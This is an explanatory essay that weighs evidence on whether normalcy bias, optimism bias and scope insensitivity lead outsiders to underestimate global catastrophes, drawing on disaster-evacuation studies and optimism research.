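# Normalcy bias, optimism bias and scope insensitivity as reasons outsiders may underestimate catastrophe

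## What does it mean to say that outsiders underestimate catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The worst case is extinction, the death of all humans, though some researchers also count an event that leaves a few thousand alive. People who study these dangers often think everyone else takes them too lightly. They tend to blame human psychology, arguing that people judge the future by what they remember, and nobody remembers a catastrophe on this scale.

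Specialists, in this dispute, are people who work on the danger in question or on catastrophic risk in general. Outsiders are everyone else, including both ordinary members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. These two groups have so little in common that a failing psychologists find in students or homeowners may be weak or absent in superforecasters. A rival explanation of why specialists are more alarmed is self-selection, meaning that people who already think a danger is large choose to study it.

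### The argument from bias

Later writers have built on the version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, gave in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He drew on psychological research on heuristics, which are quick ways of thinking that usually give a good enough answer, and biases, which are the systematic errors that come with them.

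The argument begins with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Residents of flood plains, for instance, seem to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst one worth worrying about. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people may tend to underestimate that risk. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, and any one of many events could cause extinction. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, which is higher than people tend to guess. Finally, people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Yudkowsky wrote that when a possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, it "adds one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over".

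Yudkowsky conceded that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks at the time. Each step of the argument therefore applies a finding about floods, marbles or charitable giving to a very different kind of event.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extend the argument to AI under twenty headings. They add normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of disaster as part of ordinary life and so to respond late or not at all. Their version is more guarded than the original. They repeat that people may underrate the risk of extinction because nobody can recall one, but add that frequent doomsday headlines could make people think AI is more dangerous than it is. They draw no general conclusion about optimism, because optimism and pessimism coexist and vary considerably between people. For many of the biases,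 they propose experiments to test whether the bias affects judgements about AI at all. They also mention that psychologists have named more than 200 biases without agreeing on how to classify them. With so many available, a critic can find a bias to explain any estimate that looks too low or too high.

### Probability, value and action

"Underestimate" can mean three things here. Outsiders may put the probability of a catastrophe too low. They may give too little weight to the loss, whatever probability they assign to it. Or they may do too little about it, even judged by their own beliefs and values.

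Economists keep these apart with a standard model of choice under risk, which Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *The Five Neglects*, use as their yardstick. The decision maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and picks the option with the best total. For a single danger this comes down to

expected loss = *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability and *L* is the size of the loss. Complaints about probability concern *p*, complaints about value concern *L*, and complaints about action concern the fit between the product and what people do. Errors in *p* and *L* multiply. Someone who is ten times too low on each is a hundred times too low on the expected loss.

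Suppose that a dam above a town has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this decade, and that its failure would drown 8,000 people. When a pollster asks a resident for the odds, she correctly answers 1 in 100. She offers $50 towards repairs, but would have offered the same if the dam threatened only eight people. Unless $50 is all she can spare, she is ignoring the difference between 80 expected deaths and 0.08. When the collector comes round, she gives nothing, so her conduct falls short even of her stated valuation. Teaching her the true odds would not help, since she already knows them.

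Many Americans seem to consider nuclear war fairly likely without treating it as a pressing problem. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Yet in mid-2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine and commentators discussing escalation, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. Similarly, in the 1980s two researchers at the University of New Hampshire found that 44 percent of their students thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, but only 12 percent took part in anything directly related to the arms race.

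Rendall argues that availability leads people to underestimate rare catastrophes, including nuclear war. The survey figures do not fit that part of the argument well. Rendall roughly estimates the yearly risk as closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and even a full 1 percent a year would compound to only about 40 percent over fifty years. The public's answer of 50 percent is therefore not obviously too low, though it probably also reflects fear of a terrorist bomb as well as nuclear war. The public does not give the danger priority, but some of the reasons Rendall offers for this are not errors of judgement, though they may reflect resignation or selfishness. Many Americans and Russians want disarmament but doubt that it is feasible. People also enjoy the benefits of nuclear deterrence now, while later generations will bear much of the expected harm.

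Yudkowsky's chapter mixes the complaints most visibly when discussing why, if an existential risk is real, more people aren't doing something about it. Some of its answers concern probability, such as the lack of any memory of past extinctions, or the habit of treating good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its safety. Another concerns value, because donors prefer gambles with better odds and neglect the stakes. Others concern only action, such as the ease of buying moral satisfaction from some other charity. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, in which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) summarizes a talk by Professor Wiener, contains a similar mixture. Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to the "unavailability" of examples, numbness in the face of mass death, and weak deterrence of those who create the risk.

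The biases that writers cite most often in this debate sort roughly as follows.

| Bias | What people do | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | Probability too low for unremembered events, too high for vivid ones |
| Absolute optimism | Judge a bad event to be less likely than it is | Probability too low |
| Comparative optimism | Judge their own risk to be lower than that of similar people | Probability too low, but only for oneself |
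| Neglect of cumulative risk | Miss how small chances add up over many periods | Probability too low |
| Normalcy bias | Read signs of disaster as ordinary life | Probability too low, or action too late |
| Scope insensitivity | Value prevention at nearly the same amount whatever the size of the harm | Value too low |
| Psychic numbing | Feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows | Value too low |
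| Compassion collapse | Feel or give less in total as the number of victims grows | Value too low, or action too small |
| Bystander effect | Act less readily when other people are present | Action too small |

Some of these, such as the bystander effect, do not fit neatly in one row. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room. Of the people sitting alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors trained to ignore it. One explanation is that each person believes there is a fire but leaves it to somebody else, which is purely a failure to act. The other is that each person sees that the others are calm and concludes that there is no fire, which is an error about probability. Counting who stayed seated does not show which explanation is right. Normalcy bias has the same ambiguity, and to resolve it researchers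 have to ask people what they believed as well as watch what they did.

Ignoring part of a risk does not always lead people to underreact. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. Students offered more to remove the larger risk when the researchers described the cancer in neutral terms, but about the same for either risk when they described it in gruesome detail. People who ignore probability like this will overreact to tiny risks. Berger and colleagues expect people to make the opposite mistake, ignoring the size of the loss, mainly with dangers that nobody has experienced or thought much about, such as an asteroid strike.

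### How to show a bias when nobody knows the answer

Psychologists can show that people misjudge the number of deaths from diabetes by comparing their estimates with recorded deaths, but there is no such record for extinction. Yet calling an answer biased requires some standard to compare it with. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a review of the concept, Hahn and Harris (2014) stress how much the measurement of bias depends on a model of the best possible answer. In practice, researchers compare a person's answers with outcomes, with that person's other answers, or with the answers people give when something irrelevant changes.

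Comparing estimates with outcomes is the most convincing method, but it is the hardest to apply to extinction. Suppose a specialist puts the risk for a century at 10 percent, an outsider puts it at 1 percent, and the century passes safely. The specialist gave that result a 90 percent chance and the outsider gave it 99 percent, so it is evidence for the outsider's estimate by a factor of only 1.1, which is very weak. If extinction had occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Researchers therefore test people on questions that do have answers and assume that the errors carry over to extinction. Their conclusions depend heavily on which questions they pick. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people greatly overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death and greatly underestimated common ones. If that pattern held for extinction, people would overestimate the risk. A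 follow-up found that the errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths, so publicity may matter more than rarity. It is unclear what that implies for extinction, which has never happened to humans but is often depicted in films.

Incoherence is easier to establish. In the standard demonstration, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate, and 89 percent of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error rate depends on conditions. Roy-Stang and Davies report a replication in which 58 percent made the mistake, and 33 percent when the experimenters offered a mild incentive. The same check works for catastrophes. Someone who gives nuclear war a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity this century,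 and gives all causes together a 1 in 500 chance, has made a mistake whatever the true probabilities are. But we can't tell from the contradiction which number is wrong, or whether the person's real view is too low or too high. Someone who answers "zero" to every such question would also pass the check, because those answers are consistent with each other.

The remaining method is to change something that should not affect people's estimates and see whether the estimates change. In the classic case, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 15 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. This shows that the wheel influenced the answers, whatever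 the true percentage was. If estimates of the probability of extinction also shift depending on whether the question asks for a percentage or for "1 in X", then they are unstable. Instability is a defect, but it does not show that the estimates are too low.

People's valuations of losses can't be checked against an outcome, but incoherence and sensitivity to wording can reveal faults in them too. In one study, people rated their support for an airport safety measure on a scale from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it 10.4 on average, while those who read that it would save 98 percent of 150 lives gave it 13.6. Whatever 150 lives are worth, saving most of them cannot be better than saving them all. For actions, the natural comparison is between what people do and what they should do given their own stated beliefs and values. Doing less than that counts as a bias only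 if they could have done something useful.

### Why disagreement with specialists is not enough

When specialists and outsiders disagree about a risk, at least one group is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which, so the gap between their estimates isn't necessarily the outsiders' bias. Specialists misjudge things too, even in fields where they can check their work. Yudkowsky describes seven internationally known engineers who estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. In another study, physicians judged the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. They overestimated it in the patients about whom they were most confident, putting it at 88 percent on average when fewer than 20 percent had the disease.

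Self-selection is another difficulty, because it can produce a gap between specialists and outsiders even if nobody has learned anything. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 think that some danger has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and 900 think the chance is 1 percent. Their average is 2.9 percent. Now suppose 30 of the worried students and 9 of the others make a career of studying the danger. These new specialists average 15.6 percent on their first day at work. The worried students may have been right all along, and years of study may give them good reasons that they lacked at the start, but the gap would look the same if they were wrong.

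## Do people ignore warnings when a disaster is under way?

In his 1986 survey of disaster research, *Human System Responses to Disaster*, the American sociologist Thomas Drabek described disbelief as the initial response to a disaster warning. In 1994 the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon defined normalcy bias as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it will bring. They also described an opposite error, abnormalcy bias, which is underestimating how well people cope once disaster strikes. Popular writers adopted the idea of normalcy bias but mostly ignored abnormalcy bias.

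Drabek, Omer and Alon all made claims about what people believe, but most of the evidence writers cite for normalcy bias is about how long people took to leave.

### From warning to action

People rarely leave as soon as they hear an alarm. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) divides the time before people leave a burning building into three phases: before the alarm, looking for information, and taking first protective actions. Together these can last longer than the walk to safety. Before leaving, a person has to notice a cue, such as smoke or a siren, work out what it means, and conclude that it threatens them personally.

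The review compares noticing a threat to signal detection, the problem of picking out a real signal from background noise. Someone who treats every odd smell as a fire will never miss one, but will often run outside because of burnt toast. Waiting for flames prevents most of these false alarms but can be fatal. Nobody can avoid both mistakes entirely, so a slow response to a real fire is partly a consequence of not reacting to every false alarm.

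Researchers call the search for confirmation of a warning "milling". In a 2001 study by Drabek, cited in Ripley's *Time* article *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), most people told to leave before a hurricane or flood checked with four or more sources, such as relatives, newscasters and officials, before deciding what to do. Milling can look a lot like denial. Elia Zedeño was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's north tower when a plane hit it on 11 September 2001. She felt the building lurch, shouted to ask what was happening, and hoped somebody would shout back that everything was fine. A colleague screamed at her to get out. She then walked in circles looking for things to take, and remembers picking up a book.

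### The World Trade Center

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made the most thorough study of the World Trade Center evacuation on 11 September 2001. It telephoned 803 survivors, chosen at random from lists of people with entry badges, and conducted more than 225 interviews face to face. Half of the north tower's survivors had started to leave within 3 minutes of the impact, though on the floors just below it this took 5 minutes. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, 2005) lists what they did first: 70 percent talked to others, 46 percent gathered belongings, 30 percent helped someone and 3 percent carried on working. By the time a second plane hit the south tower, 16 minutes after the first, 92 percent of the north tower's survivors had started to leave.

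The south tower was undamaged for those 16 minutes. At 9:00, three minutes before the second plane arrived, a public-address announcement told people there that their tower was secure and that they should return to their offices. Even so, between 86 and 91 percent of the survivors had begun to leave before the plane hit. Figures from survivors overstate how quickly people left, because many of the slowest on the upper floors died. But NIST estimated that about 75 percent of everyone above the 78th floor, including those who died, got below the impact zone in time. Some of the remaining quarter may have been obeying the announcement, so that figure probably overstates how many ignored the danger of their own accord.

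The interviewers also asked people whether they had thought their lives were in danger. In the south tower, 29 percent said they had thought so when they first realised something was wrong, and 42 percent just before they left their floor. Most of these survivors therefore left without thinking their lives were in danger. An observer who inferred their beliefs from the fact that they left would have overestimated how alarmed many of them were.

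Disbelief does not fully explain milling. If it did, the people who felt most threatened should have milled the least. But in NIST's statistical models, people who met smoke or damage were more likely to look for further information, which delayed them. In the south tower, a sense of immediate danger also made people more likely to look for information.

In other surveys of the same evacuation, perceived danger mattered more. Kinateder and colleagues describe one with 1,444 respondents, in which those who considered the situation serious had nearly four times the odds of leaving with little delay. In another, with 1,139 respondents, people who perceived less risk waited longer. But an analysis of NIST's interviews found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay. All of these studies relied on people's memories, and people who know how the day ended may misremember how worried they were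 at the start.

A 2017 systematic review by Thompson, Garfin and Silver found that people were more likely to evacuate from natural disasters if they perceived more risk, had evacuated before or had a plan for evacuating. Beliefs about danger are therefore one influence among several.

### Tsunami and rain in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that reached some places within the hour. *Evacuation*, a briefing on the disaster's lessons by Ishiwatari and Arakida, reports that about 602,000 people were in the areas that flooded, of whom about 20,000 died or went missing. When the Japanese government surveyed people at evacuation centres, 57 percent said they had left at once, 31 percent had done something else first, and 11 percent had left only when the tsunami was in sight. Short delays made little difference to these survivors. The water caught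 up with 5 percent of those who left at once and 7 percent of those who did something else first, but about half of those who waited until they could see it.

The people who waited longest fit the idea of normalcy bias fairly well. About 70 percent of them had not thought the tsunami would reach them, or had not been concerned about it. Those who left at once were more likely to have expected it to reach them, but only half of them had.

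Surveys at evacuation centres leave out people who died. Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, could include them because they happened to have surveyed older people in the coastal city of Iwanuma seven months before the disaster. Of 860 participants in the district that flooded, 33 died on the day, although the wave took 70 minutes to arrive. About 10 percent of those living within a kilometre of the sea died, compared with 0.5 percent of those living more than two kilometres away. The odds of dying were about four times as high for people with severe symptoms of depression as for people without symptoms. The researchers suggest several reasons why residents stayed, including power cuts, a false sense of security after earlier alerts, and efforts to help relatives. They also mention that normality bias, another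 name for normalcy bias, may have contributed, but they did not measure it.

The people who died may not have been much slower to leave than those who survived. Weathernews, a Japanese forecasting company, collected accounts from 5,296 of its users, some of whom described people who had been killed. Survivors took 19 minutes on average to start evacuating, and those who died took 21. The accounts of the dead are second-hand and rough, and a few people who never left might not show up in the averages. Still, a two-minute difference suggests that distance, traffic and the height of the water accounted for many of the deaths.

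Some people underestimated the tsunami because they trusted experts who had underestimated it, and died as a result. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first estimate of the tsunami's height three minutes after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, and the estimate was much too low. It later raised the figure, but power and communication failures kept the correction from some towns. Ishiwatari and Arakida describe residents who felt safe because the predicted wave was lower than their sea wall, and others who delayed because official hazard maps showed their homes as safe. About 40 percent of evacuees went to shelters that local governments had designated, and the tsunami flooded the shelters of about 30 percent of that group. At Okawa Elementary School, teachers led the children to the playground, as they had practised. No one had chosen a refuge from tsunamis in advance, and the wave overtook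 them on the way to a nearby bridge. Seventy-four of the 108 pupils died or went missing.

After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the prefecture ran a campaign of disaster education. According to *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021), the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2 percent in 2015 to 57.2 percent in 2018. But when heavy rain came in 2018, only 0.74 percent of people evacuated.

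Ohtake's figure does not by itself show mass denial, because it covers people in general and not just those whose homes stood below a dangerous slope. The rains killed more than 100 people in a prefecture of about 2.8 million, an average risk of roughly 1 in 25,000. Many residents would have gained little by driving to a school gymnasium at night through a storm. People living below the slopes faced a far higher risk, so a good test of normalcy bias would be to count how many of them left.

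Ohtake accepts that some residents may have weighed the evidence and rationally stayed at home. Others may have meant to leave but kept putting it off, because the trouble of going to a shelter is certain and immediate while the benefit is uncertain. People also copy their neighbours. In an experiment, Hiroshima residents said they were more willing to evacuate when messages told them that doing so would encourage others to leave. People who respond to such a message may already have understood the danger. *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, an analysis of 10,384 survivors of the 2011 disaster, also found that what people around them did influenced whether they left.

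### Where the 70 or 80 percent comes from

Websites often state that 70 or 80 percent of people display normalcy bias in a disaster. io9's 2013 article *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which other writers cite, gives a figure of about 70 percent without naming a study. It lists *Time* among its sources, and its other figures resemble those Ripley gave there. Ripley wrote that 10 to 15 percent of people in disasters stay calm and act effectively, that another 15 percent or less become hysterical, and that the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the two small groups from 100 leaves 70 to 80 percent.

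Ripley drew on the British psychologist John Leach to describe how most people behave. His *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004) is about victims who die despite a reasonable chance of escape. The Week's *They lived to tell the tale* credits Leach with a "Theory of 10-80-10", in which about 80 percent of people are "stunned and bewildered". This theory may be the reason the 70 percent figure changed to 80 percent.

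The split is older than Leach's paper. Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues (2020), in *The emergency reaction questionnaire*, trace it to the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who interviewed disaster survivors and published *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* in 1951. By their account, Tyhurst found that about 15 percent of people acted in an organised way, 15 percent froze in shock, and 70 percent were disorganised to some degree. In other summaries, Tyhurst describes the majority as stunned and bewildered, the same words Leach used half a century later.

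So the famous figure seems to rest on psychiatric interviews from around 1950. Tyhurst was describing how people act when disaster hits them and in the period that follows, which is different from disbelieving a warning. Someone who wanders about in a daze after an explosion has not mistaken the situation for a normal one. None of the sources in this chain measures how common it is for people to disbelieve warnings.

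Later research also fails to support the idea that most people become helpless. Zsido and colleagues report that most people in these studies behaved in an organised way and often protected others. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* accepts that about 15 percent of people freeze, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that survivors are generally passive. The highest measured rate of freezing in Ripley's article comes from a laboratory. Daniel Johnson, a psychologist who worked on safety for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, put people under pressure to perform basic but unfamiliar tasks, and about 45 percent stopped moving or speaking, often for 30 seconds or longer.

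Any estimate of how common normalcy bias is depends on which behaviors the researcher counts. Among World Trade Center survivors, 70 to 75 percent talked to somebody before leaving, and counting every such conversation as normalcy bias can produce the popular figure. Only 3 to 6 percent continued working, which is a more natural example of treating a disaster as ordinary life.

### When doubt is reasonable

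Most alarms are false, and a sensible person takes that into account. Imagine an office worker in a building where a dangerous fire breaks out on 1 day in 100,000. The alarm sounds in 95 percent of such fires. It also sounds on 1 day in 500 for some harmless reason, such as a fault or a test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the alarm she hears means a dangerous fire:

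P(fire | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0047.

That is about 1 in 210, so she is right to think that there is probably no fire. If she then smells smoke, and people smell smoke 50 times as often in real fires as in false alarms, the probability of a fire rises to about 19 percent. Milling makes sense because a few seconds of looking around, or a question to a colleague, can change a reasonable estimate by a factor of 40.

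She should sometimes leave at once rather than wait at her desk to find out, even if she is almost sure that nothing is wrong. Suppose that going outside takes 20 minutes, that waiting two minutes would add one percentage point to her chance of dying if the fire is real, and that she can otherwise expect to live another 40 years. Before she smells any smoke, the chance that the fire is real is 0.0047, so waiting would shorten her life by an average of 0.0047 × 0.01 × 40 years, or more than 16 hours. Waiting makes sense only if it would add less than about 1 in 5,000 to her chance of dying in a real fire, as it might if the fire were small and many floors away.

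False alarms are therefore a better excuse for disbelieving a warning than for failing to act on it. People who study global catastrophes reason the same way when they argue that a small probability of an enormous loss deserves a response. They are objecting to people's inaction, not to their probability estimates.

Aida and colleagues recount that authorities issued the highest level of tsunami alert in Iwanuma in February 2010 and residents evacuated, but the wave never reached land. Two days before the 2011 disaster there was a lower-level alert, and again no wave came ashore. After these false alarms, it was reasonable for residents to trust the next alert somewhat less, but not to treat it as just another alert, because the 2010 alert followed an earthquake in Chile that they could not feel, while in March 2011 the ground shook violently.

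Researchers also tend to study warnings that came true. A man who stayed at home during the alert of February 2010 lost nothing, so researchers had no reason to interview him. If he followed the same rule and stayed at home in March 2011, he became an example of normalcy bias. To show that people's threshold for action is too high, researchers would have to count the false alarms that people rightly ignored as well as the real warnings they failed to act on.

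### Leaving too readily

Sometimes far more people evacuate than officials advise to leave. In 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. That advice covered about 3,500 people, but some 144,000 left. The accident released little radiation. In September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than 2.5 million people fled Hurricane Rita on the Texas coast, many of them from places that were not under evacuation orders. They sat in traffic for many hours in extreme heat. The storm turned away from Houston, and the evacuation killed around 100 people, including 23 who died when a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire. Far fewer people died from the storm's wind and water.

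Fleeing can also be deadly when the danger is imaginary. In Turin in 2017, a crowd mistook pepper spray for gunfire and ran. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. Even a justified evacuation can do harm. Ishiwatari and Arakida report that 50 patients evacuated from Futaba Hospital, near the Fukushima nuclear plant, had died by the end of March 2011.

Zsido and colleagues conclude that panic and irrational behaviour are rare in emergencies, though confined spaces and closing exits can trigger them. *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people's behaviour in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2013) reports research by the psychologist John Drury and colleagues in which many British professionals involved in disaster planning and response endorsed myths about mass panic or helpless survivors. Omer and Alon described this as abnormalcy bias, which can cause some of the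 delay that people later blame on the public. A researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration told Ripley that he wanted more detailed airline safety briefings, but that airline representatives had repeatedly said they did not want to scare passengers.

The public errs in both directions. The Three Mile Island accident is especially hard to reconcile with a general theory of normalcy bias, because it was unfamiliar, invisible and potentially catastrophic. The dangers on specialists' lists often share these features, which seem to have made people in Pennsylvania more willing to leave.

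### From minutes to a century

Some of the psychology of evacuation could also affect how people judge distant catastrophes. A person whose neighbours and government are carrying on as usual may conclude that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is unlikely, much as an office worker is reassured during a fire alarm by colleagues who stay at their desks. Someone who has heard many failed predictions of doom may discount the next one, with some justification. The first weeks of COVID-19 and floodplain residents' reluctance to buy insurance are closer to these judgments than the evacuation of a burning tower is, because people had time to think.

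Some causes of delay in emergencies have no obvious counterpart in surveys about human extinction. Ripley attributes much of the delay to stress, which slows people's ability to absorb new information. Survey respondents are not short of time and have no belongings to collect or relatives to find, and a superforecaster may spend hours on the question. The causes of delay in an emergency therefore need not lower respondents' estimates of the risk.

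The greater difficulty is that even within a single emergency, as survivors' answers in New York and Japan show, how long people delay is a poor guide to how much danger they think they are in. Their delay can hardly show what probability they would give to a catastrophe in the next hundred years. The evacuation studies did not measure those estimates, or test whether people who study catastrophes professionally leave burning buildings sooner than others.

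## Are people too optimistic about risks that everyone shares?

Many psychologists regard optimism as a general feature of human judgement. Daniel Kahneman called it "the most significant of the cognitive biases", a remark that Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) quote in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* to challenge it. If people expect the future to be better than it turns out, they might also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. But most of the research compares what people expect for themselves with what they expect for others, so it may not apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

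Absolute optimism means underestimating a risk, while comparative optimism means thinking one's own risk is lower than other people's. Suppose smokers of a certain age have a 15 percent chance of lung cancer. A typical smoker who thinks that she and other smokers each have a 5 percent chance is absolutely optimistic but not comparatively optimistic. Another typical smoker might correctly put his own chance at 15 percent but think other smokers face 40 percent. He is comparatively optimistic, although his only mistake is overestimating other people's risk.

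### Weinstein's students

The psychologist Neil Weinstein started this line of research with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included dropping out of college and having gum problems. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones.

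Any one student could have been right, since some people do have healthy gums. But the average of everyone's risk is the average risk, so the ratings of a whole group should average zero. If they do not, the group seems to be biased. This method appealed to researchers because they could get an answer at once instead of waiting fifty years to find out who had a heart attack.

Later studies usually asked people to compare themselves with the average person on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Most of the early ones took place in North America and northern Europe. Joshi and Carter (2013), in *Unrealistic Optimism*, surveyed 200 people in India and 87 in England and found comparative optimism about bad events in both countries, with more in India. They also mention research that found this optimism far less common in East Asia, so it may not be a fixed part of human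 nature.

### How unbiased people can look optimistic

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (2011), Harris and Hahn showed that people with no bias can produce Weinstein's result if the event is rare.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 5 will get a certain disease, and suppose that they all have perfect foresight. The 95 who will stay healthy know that their risk is zero, which is far below average, so they answer −3. The 5 who will fall ill answer +3. The mean is

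(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7.

A researcher would conclude that the group was extremely optimistic, although everyone in it knows exactly what will happen to them. For the mean to be zero, each of the five would have to answer +57, but the scale stops at +3. If the healthy people gave a more restrained −1, the mean would still be −0.8. Real people don't have perfect foresight, but they do know whether they smoke and what their parents died of. The same distortion appears in a weaker form when they use such knowledge sensibly.

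Small samples make the problem worse, because a random sample is more likely to contain too few members of a rare group than too many. If a disease strikes 5 percent of people, samples of 25 will contain an average of 1.25 future patients, but almost two thirds of them will contain one or none.

Mistakes about the average person's risk can have the same effect. People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, partly because a percentage scale leaves more room for error above a small number than below it. Suppose the 100 people with perfect foresight all believe that the average person has a 20 percent chance of the disease, when the true chance is 5 percent. Their estimates of their own risk (95 zeros and five answers of 100 percent) correctly average 5 percent, but this is 15 percentage points lower than their estimate for the average person. The gap comes from their pessimism about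 other people.

Rare good events, such as marrying a millionaire, can test the objection. People who are optimists should think themselves more likely than others to experience such events. But if the pattern comes from rarity, they should think themselves less likely to, because most people know these events won't happen to them. Harris and colleagues repeated Weinstein's study with 102 female students at Cardiff University, adding some rarer good events and using a scale from −5 to +5. The students also guessed how many out of 100 students like them would experience each event.

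| Event | Own chance compared with average | Guessed frequency per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Own a home | +1.28 | 72 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | −1.38 | 13 |
| Marry a millionaire | −1.52 | 4 |
| Contract AIDS | −1.75 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | −1.21 | 13 |
| Cancer of any kind | +0.34 | 32 |
| Injury in a road accident | +0.41 | 27 |

The students rated their chances as below average overall for both the good events and the bad ones. Across all 40 events, an event's guessed frequency explained 58 percent of the variation in their comparisons, and how much they wanted it to happen explained no additional variation. They were slightly pessimistic about cancer in general, which they considered common, but apparently optimistic about lung cancer, which they considered rarer.

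Egocentrism is a second explanation for these results. People may consider how unlikely an event is for themselves and forget that it is just as unlikely for everyone else. This error would not come from wishful thinking, and it would also make people pessimistic about rare good events. An earlier study by Chambers and colleagues did find some effect of desirability after accounting for frequency, though one group rated the events and another made the comparisons.

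Harris and colleagues also ran experiments in which everybody received the same information. In one, students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some contaminated with a virus that was often fatal. Half estimated their own chance of being put in a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. If anything, the estimates for Sarah were lower. In two later experiments, people could lose a real £5 note, and again they did not think their own loss less likely than someone else's. People may have more reason for wishful thinking about their actual health than about hypothetical hospital beds or £5 notes. Still, if comparative optimism is as strong and general as textbooks suggest, it should have appeared in at least one of these experiments.

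*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of research, argues that the objection mainly affects comparisons averaged over a group. Absolute optimism is not vulnerable in the same way, because the researcher compares an estimate with the facts.

### Good news and bad news

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked why people remain optimistic when life keeps giving them evidence against it. Their experiment with 19 volunteers in a brain scanner became the model for much of the later research. It covered 80 unpleasant events, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease, and for each event it had three steps:

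1. The volunteer estimated the chance that the event would happen to them.
2. The screen showed the average chance for a person living in similar circumstances.
3. In a second session, the volunteer estimated their own chance again.

In an example illustrating the task, two people estimate their chance of cancer and then learn that the average is 30 percent. The person who first said 40 percent has received good news and comes down by 9 points, to 31 percent. The other, who first said 10 percent, has received bad news and goes up by only 4 points, to 14 percent.

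Fifteen of the 19 volunteers revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The slope relating the size of the surprise to the size of the revision averaged 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news. Volunteers remembered the unwelcome figures as accurately as the welcome ones, so forgetting does not explain the difference. The researchers reported that activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked unwelcome surprises less closely in people who scored high on a questionnaire about general optimism.

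Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this asymmetry is also a statistical artefact. A person's own risk can differ from the average, so failing to move towards the average need not be a mistake. For example, a woman might believe that the average risk of being robbed is 40 percent, but that her own is only 10 percent because she rarely goes out at night. She then learns that the true average is 30 percent. The experiment counts this as bad news because 30 percent is higher than her estimate for herself, but it is good news for her because robbery is rarer than she thought.

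Bayes' rule gives the revision she should make. Expressed as odds, her own risk is (0.1/0.9) ÷ (0.4/0.6), or one sixth, of what she takes the average risk to be. If she still believes in that advantage, her new odds should be

(0.3/0.7) × 1/6 = 1/14,

which is a probability of about 7 percent. She should lower her estimate by 3 points, but the experiment would record her as someone who resisted bad news.

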